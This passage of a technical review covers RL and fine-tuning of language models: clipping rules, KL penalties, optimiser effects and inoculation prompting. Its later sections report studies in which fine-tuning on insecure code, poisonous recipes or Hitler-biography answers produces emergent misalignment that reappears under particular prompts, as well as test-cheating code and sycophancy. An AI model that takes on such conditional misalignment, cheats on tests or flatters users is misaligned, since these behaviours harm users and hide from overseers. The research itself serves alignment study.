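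AERO also discards many wrong answers from mixed groups, and it trained on about 4.6 answers per prompt instead of 16. Total training compute fell by 48% for the smaller model and 47% for the larger one, while accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Much of that saving must come from using fewer answers in each update. Since AERO changes the sampling, the baseline and the selection of answers together, its results give little evidence of how much the restored signal contributes.

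### Clipping: some methods restore gradients and others remove them

Ratio clipping can remove the signal even from a correct answer, and researchers have proposed opposite changes to the rule.

DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. GPPO, the method Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Klear-Reasoner*, never removes a gradient completely. When a token's ratio crosses a limit, GPPO multiplies the token's gradient by the limit rather than by the actual ratio. Liu and Chen instead extend clipping to the two cases that the standard rule leaves unclipped. The table compares the multipliers for advantages of 1 and −1.

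| Advantage | Ratio ρ | GRPO | GPPO | Liu and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Su and colleagues compared GPPO with DAPO's higher limit on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning through SFT. GPPO did better on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They suggest that this is because rewarded tokens at important decision points keep their gradients and because the model learns faster from its failures. They present this comparison only as training curves, without final scores or a measure of variation between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

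The headline scores of the finished model, Klear-Reasoner-8B, don't measure that benefit. The model scored 75.6% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 1.5 million examples, 83.2% after RL, and 90.5% when the limit on answer length was raised from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The RL stage also gave partial credit for programs that passed some of their tests and added an SFT loss on the model's own correct answers. In a separate test, adding that loss to the ordinary GRPO objective raised AIME 2024 from 78.1% to 79.4% and AIME 2025 from 68.0% to 70.4%.

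Liu and Chen's experiments are much easier to interpret because their runs use the same data, optimiser and rewards and differ only in the clipping rule. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, reusing each batch of answers for four passes. They sampled 64 answers to each of 100 competition problems, and the table gives averages over three competitions.

| Clipping rule | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
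|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| DAPO's higher limit | 36.5 | 69.5 |
| No gradient for penalised tokens above ρ = 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| No gradient for penalised tokens above ρ = 1.2 | 37.7 | 67.2 |
| No gradient for rewarded tokens below ρ = 0.8 | 32.6 | 61.9 |
| Both of the last two rules | 38.3 | 70.3 |

DAPO's small increase in one limit raised average accuracy by 2.0 points and let the model solve nine more of the 100 problems at least once. On the 1.7-billion-parameter version, average accuracy rose by 0.6 points and the share of problems solved at least once rose by 5.6 points. Clipping all four cases gave the highest average accuracy at both sizes, but its 1.8-point lead over DAPO on the larger model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.107). Each result comes from a single training run, and the statistical tests don't account for variation between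 runs.

Restoring a gradient and removing one can both help because the two methods change different cases. DAPO lets unlikely tokens from successful answers rise further. Liu and Chen's most useful change removes the gradient that would push down tokens in failed answers after their probabilities have risen. Both methods can preserve more of the model's alternatives, which is consistent with the larger gains over 64 attempts. When Liu and Chen removed the gradient only from rewarded tokens that had become less likely, average accuracy fell. This is unsurprising, since that gradient corrects the model towards a successful answer.

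Their explanation for the improvement is less convincing than the result. They blame the unlimited multiplier applied to penalised tokens, and observed a ratio as high as 40.5. They argue that a few extreme cases made the model's output far less varied, even though only about two tokens in a thousand had ratios above 1.2.

A limit of 3 would remove those extreme cases, yet it left accuracy unchanged and entropy at 0.032, compared with 0.036 under GRPO. When all four limits were set 0.2 away from a ratio of 1, entropy was 0.39. When Liu and Chen then moved only the limit for penalised tokens from 1.2 to 1.3, entropy fell to 0.045. They conclude that having a finite limit matters more than its value, but these results suggest the opposite. The extra tokens that the higher limit lets through have multipliers only slightly above normal. Either moderate updates add up to a large effect over many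 steps, or the runs are so sensitive that one seed is not enough. The experiment shows that the clipping rule matters, but not that oversized updates are the reason.

### KL penalties that should have been equivalent

Shah and colleagues ran a similarly controlled comparison of KL penalties. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with RLOO and varied only the estimator, its place in the program and the penalty strength β (from 0.05 to 1). In theory, all the versions penalise the same distance from the reference model.

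With K1 in the loss, the penalty's expected gradient is zero, so training should have gone as it did without a penalty. Some runs did, but others became unstable, including Qwen's at β = 1 and Llama's at every β except 0.1. Noise from the penalty can apparently destabilize a run by itself. K3 in the reward was worse and led to partial or complete collapse at every β.

The other two versions trained stably. K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, beat K3 in the loss, which GRPO usually uses. The table gives the average relative improvement, so a 6% gain on a score of 50 would be 3 points.

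| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute these gains to the correct gradient, but K3 in the loss can also constrain the model much more strongly than the true KL at the same β, as the two-answer example showed. Since smaller β gave better results for both versions, K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it constrained the model more. Comparing each version at its own best β, or at the same final distance from the reference model, would help settle this.

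They also tested training in which the answers came from a policy several updates out of date, a common way to save time in large runs. None of the four versions (K1 or K3, in the reward or in the loss) gives the exact gradient in this setting. Training Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles became unstable without a KL penalty, with K1 in the loss, and with K3 in the reward. It stayed stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

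The direction of the penalty's pull is a better explanation for that pattern, since an exact gradient can't account for it. In the two-answer example, only the two stable versions pull a policy with a high success rate back towards the reference model. Stability seems to depend more on the penalty pulling in the right direction than on its having exactly the right size.

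## Evidence from whole training runs: from gradient to lasting change in behaviour

A gradient describes one step, and a training run takes hundreds or thousands. So even where a larger error gives a larger gradient, a model that starts further from its target doesn't necessarily change more by the end of the run. In the two-answer example, whether it does depends on the objective. The table gives p after 16 time units, using the earlier equations for cross-entropy and expected reward.

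| Starting p | After cross-entropy | After expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Under cross-entropy, the model with the larger gap changes about twice as much as the undecided model. Under expected reward, it hardly changes, while the undecided model gains 0.42. With unlimited training time, p would approach 1 in all four cases. The model with the larger gap would then change more under either objective, because it started further from 1. A correlation between initial gap and final change may therefore show only that training finished.

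Real runs add an optimiser, other examples that pull on the same weights, and other prompts that the change may or may not reach.

### How the optimiser changes the step

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Its step is

−η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient in a run were half as large, m and √v would both halve, and the step would be almost the same. Halving every error therefore barely changes the step, as long as the gradients shrink in proportion.

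If the errors halve partway through a run, the update does shrink for a while, because v averages over more steps than m. When v averages over about 1,000 steps, the update drops to roughly half its original size, then recovers to about 70% after 1,000 steps and 93% after 3,000. When v averages over only 20 steps, the update recovers to 93% after about 60 steps.

The effect of Adam depends on whether examples share weights. If a batch has two examples with gradients of 0.9 and 0.01 on the same weight, the average gradient is 0.455, and the example with the larger error supplies 99% of it. On the first step of a run, m/√v equals 1, so the weight moves by η. Halving both gradients would leave the step and the 99% share unchanged. If the smaller gradient were −0.01, the weight would still move by η in the direction set by the larger one.

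Now suppose each example has its own weight. The average gradients on the two weights are 0.45 and 0.005, so plain gradient descent would move one weight 90 times as far as the other. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size and moves both weights by η, so the difference in error doesn't affect how far they move.

A language model is somewhere in between. Most of its weights serve many examples, so large errors keep much of their influence, but a weight that matters only for one kind of text can take full-sized steps on small gradients. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, though, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves, however large the individual gradients are.

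Many programs also clip the gradient norm, which is different from ratio clipping. If the whole batch's gradient is longer than a set limit, the program shrinks it to that limit. With a common limit of 1, it divides a gradient of length 4 by 4 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Every example's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the gradients of 0.9 and 0.01 keep their ratio. But a batch full of large errors can't have more effect than a batch that just reaches the limit. With Adam, this matters mainly for occasional extreme batches, because if nearly every batch exceeds the limit, clipping gives them all the same length, and Adam rescales that length anyway.

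### Adding up the steps

The total change in a weight is the sum of its steps, so direction matters as much as size. A hundred steps of size 1 in the same direction add up to 100, while a hundred steps in random directions typically leave the weight about 10 from where it started. A large error that training soon corrects may contribute a few big steps and then nothing. Two groups of examples that push the weight in opposite directions can produce gradients throughout the run with little net effect.

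More examples of a behaviour don't necessarily produce much more of it, either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and programs with security holes. Training on such programs can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if insecure code made up 20% of the training data, and 25.0% of the time if it made up 90%. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell.

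Without the Python prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The weights were the same in both tests, so the size of the change in behaviour depended on how closely the test prompt resembled the training data. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was harmless recipes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to a user bored on a road trip. In both experiments, training would seem to have changed almost nothing if the models were tested only on ordinary prompts.

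### RL's Razor: forgetting and distance from the base model

Other studies compare whole runs by how far they move a model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used SFT and RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of combinations of settings for both methods. The RL runs used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. In mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models. They measured forgetting by testing each trained model on six unrelated benchmarks. The RL models kept nearly all their old abilities as they learned the new task, but the SFT models lost a good deal, most of all in mathematics.

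Training language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a small network. The network first learned to label pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. It then trained only on the digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Labelling clothes served as the old skill. The researchers trained about 500 models per method, and the next table shows how well different measures of change predicted forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

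| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the base model to the trained model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Forgetting followed the change in the model's answers, measured by KL divergence, much more closely than the distance its weights had moved. KL predicted forgetting less well in the language models, where R² was 0.71, than in the small network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. The near-perfect fit therefore seems specific to the small network.

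RL moved the model less because it trained on the model's own answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed GRPO's penalties for wrong answers and reinforced only the model's own correct ones, the results hardly changed. An offline preference method that penalised wrong answers behaved like SFT. SFT could also match RL if its training answers came from an RL-trained model. In the digit task, SFT did better than RL when its labels came from the fully correct distribution closest to the base model.

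The paper also proves that policy gradient converges to the fully correct policy nearest the base model. The proof assumes that each round fits the model completely to its own correct answers. Actual policy gradient takes a small step each time, and these steps favour correct answers that are already common. To see how much this matters, suppose a base model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If each answer has its own logit, training until 99% of the answers are correct gives these results:

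| Training | A | B | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible policy | 0.74 | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Expected reward | 0.95 | 0.04 | 2.20 |
| SFT on A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.38 |
| SFT on B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.28 |

RL doesn't quite reach the minimum, and B ends up much rarer than the proof implies. SFT on A ends only slightly further away. SFT on B starts with the larger error, 0.9 against 0.7, and moves the model much further, so here a larger initial gap does lead to a larger final change. RL avoids most of that change because it mainly reinforces A.

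### How few weights RL changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL, which in this paper includes preference methods such as DPO, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL, which shows that a large change in behaviour doesn't require changing most of the weights.

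Weights counted as unchanged may have received updates too small to register, because the models store their weights in bfloat16, a compact number format with low precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.00006. If Adam moves such a weight by 0.000001 at each step, a change takes about 60 steps in the same direction to show, but if the program rounds after every step, the weight never changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared.

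The difference between SFT and RL could still mean that RL makes smaller changes, or changes that cancel more often. Mukherjee and colleagues saw some cancellation in a run of PRIME, an RL method that also rewards individual steps of reasoning. About 20% of the weights ended up different, and a further 8% changed during training but returned to their starting values. However, most of the comparison between SFT and RL uses public models, and possible differences in their learning rates and run lengths could explain part of the gap.

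Gradient-norm clipping and KL penalties had little effect on how sparse the weight updates were. The best predictor of sparsity was the probability the model already assigned to its training data. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81% unchanged when it followed SFT on similar data, but only about 7% without that earlier SFT.

This fits the idea that a smaller gap leads to a smaller change, but DPO's measure of error can't explain the difference, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The difference must come from the gradients of the log-probabilities, which tend to be larger for unlikely tokens.

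### Inoculation prompting: shrinking the gap on purpose

These comparisons change the training data or the objective along with the gap. Inoculation prompting can keep the training answers fixed and change only the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in all capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. In another run, they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing. This model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

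The method also works on harmful traits. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of them insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt narrows the gap between what the model already does and what the data demonstrate, so there is less pressure to change. Suppose the first Spanish token has a probability of 0.001 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. Its cross-entropy error then falls from 0.999 to 0.05. With Adam, smaller gradients overall wouldn't by themselves mean smaller steps, but the prompt also changes the relative size of the errors. Those on the capitals are still large, so they now supply most of each step.

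*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reward. Training on flawed data acts like a reward of β log(q/π) for the trait, where q is how often the trait appears in the data and π is how often the initial model shows it. If q is 50% and π is 1%, the reward is 3.9β. A prompt that raises π to 50% reduces the reward to zero. One that raises π to 90% makes it negative, so training under that prompt would discourage the trait. In a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of one of the research projects thinks the method works because the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data.

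If this explanation is right, prompts that elicit a trait more strongly before training should also suppress it better afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing prompts. The correlation was 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both excessive agreement with users and code that cheats on tests. Each figure comes from a fairly small set of prompts, some of them unrelated to the trait, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts.

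The base version of Qwen 2 was an exception. None of the prompts made it cheat on tests before training, yet inoculation still reduced cheating. This is some evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it. Since SFT supplies the earlier tokens of the reference answer, a prompt can make the later tokens of a cheating solution much more likely even if the model never starts one.

Tan and colleagues ran a better test of cause and effect. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". After this training, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before. "You are Alice" was a weaker inoculation against capitals.

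### Less learning, or learning confined to the prompt?

The main rival explanation is conditionalization. The model may learn the trait but connect it to the training prompt, so the trait seldom appears without that prompt. In the formula from Ren's thesis, the change on ordinary prompts could be smaller because G, the error on the training prompt, is smaller (the gap explanation) or because K, the influence of that prompt on others, is smaller (conditionalization).

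An irrelevant prompt can separate the two, because it changes the context without eliciting the trait. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested such prompts in seven set-ups. In most set-ups, a fixed sentence such as a fact about Venus suppressed some traits, occasionally as much as a real inoculation prompt. In the Spanish-and-capitals task, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more.

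They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which should make it harder for the model to attach the trait to one phrase. This often restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also brought back some of the unwanted one. They conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of the effect, and that its share varies between set-ups. Their results come from small models with one random seed per condition.

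One of their observations supports the gap explanation in the extreme case. When the prompt asked for exactly what the training answers contained, the loss could hardly fall, and the model learned very little, even of the trait the researchers wanted.

Another way to separate the explanations is to test the model with the inoculation prompt still in place. If the model has learned less, it should show little extra misbehaviour even then. Dubiński and colleagues often found the opposite. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, the model in most runs called itself Hitler in 1% of answers or fewer, compared with 31% after training without inoculation. With the prompt restored, it did so nearly every time. The instruction "Never adopt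 any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back.

Total learning clearly didn't fall in this run. But the prompt was probably a weak test of the gap explanation, because asking for an unexpected character does little to make Hitler's favourite composer a likely answer. Most of the gap would have remained, and the model could learn to close it whenever the prompt was present.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain why such odd prompts work. The prompts that brought back a suppressed behaviour most strongly were those that put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of wording predicted this less well. These are correlations in one family of models, but we would expect them from conditionalization.

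Other results are hard to explain by conditionalization alone. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection also remained when the test included the training prompt, which should have brought back a trait tied to that prompt.

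### Varying the size of the gap

The most direct test is in an appendix to *Conditional misalignment*. Dubiński and colleagues had five models write deliberately wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions. They sorted the five answers to each question by negative log-likelihood, the cross-entropy loss before training, and built five datasets that ran from least to most surprising. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on each dataset, with and without an inoculation prompt, and tested every trained model with that prompt.

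| Training data | Misaligned answers, inoculated | Misaligned answers, not inoculated |
|---|---|---|
| Least surprising (mean loss 0.53) | 0.2% | 17.9% to 24.9% across all five datasets, |
| Second most surprising (mean loss 1.60) | 8.7% | with a slight downward trend |
| Most surprising | 7.4% | |

With inoculation, the final change was larger when the initial loss was larger, up to a point. Qwen3-32B showed a similar rise, from 2.7% to 15.8%. Training and testing used the same prompt, so a weak connection between two different prompts can't explain the trend. However, the five datasets also differed in the source of their answers. The least surprising answers came mostly from the model itself and the most surprising ones from smaller or less similar models, so style or content may also have mattered.

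Without inoculation, the relation disappeared, probably because every dataset then taught the model to lie without being asked. The behavioural gap was therefore large no matter who had written the lies, and differences in loss between datasets would mostly have reflected wording. If so, total loss is a poor measure of the gap that matters for a particular trait.

Training a model on its own answers doesn't always reduce the change in behaviour either. GPT-4.1 was trained on bad security advice written by either itself or a Qwen model. When the training prompts asked for bad advice for teaching purposes, GPT-4.1's own answers caused no misalignment, while Qwen's caused 11.6% when the test prompt resembled the training prompt. With plain training prompts, GPT-4.1's own answers caused more misalignment than Qwen's, 76.8% against 56.3%.

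The evidence therefore supports the gap explanation as one cause of inoculation's effect, alongside conditionalization. No experiment has yet measured how much each contributes. Most of this evidence comes from SFT, but Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning.

Reducing the pressure towards an unwanted behaviour also doesn't teach the model the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely learned to correct those claims.

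### Distance from a written specification

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. A study could measure how often a model breaks each rule before and after a training run, then check whether its behaviour changed most on the rules it had broken most often. A brief search for such studies from 2025 and 2026 found none.

The closest studies compare finished models. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how consistently models followed their own developers' guidelines. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. *BMMS* (2026) tested several models against OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution, and found that a newer model scored 0.09 higher than an older one from the same company. Two generations of a model differ in far more than one training run, so we can infer little from this difference about how the initial gap affected the result.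 *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a test of whether models choose the answers that a constitution requires, which could be used to compare a model before and after training. The paper's 3-billion-parameter models scored about 67% on this test.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) follows models through successive stages of training, but it measures their distance from the usual answers of 105 other models, not from a specification. For OLMo 3.1 32B, that distance fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 during SFT, then to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after RL. The largest drop came during SFT, which also started from the largest distance, so these results can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the training method.

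A before-and-after study would need to avoid a similar problem. Compliance can rise by 80 points on a rule that a model breaks 80% of the time, but by only 2 points on one it breaks 2% of the time, so any successful training will tend to produce a correlation between initial error rate and improvement. Chance strengthens this correlation, because the rules that look worst in a small sample will usually look better in the next one even without training. Researchers could remove the effect of chance by ranking the rules on one set of prompts and measuring the change on another. To learn whether the initial error rate itself affects improvement, they would also have to vary it while keeping the rule, the training method and the number of examples the same.
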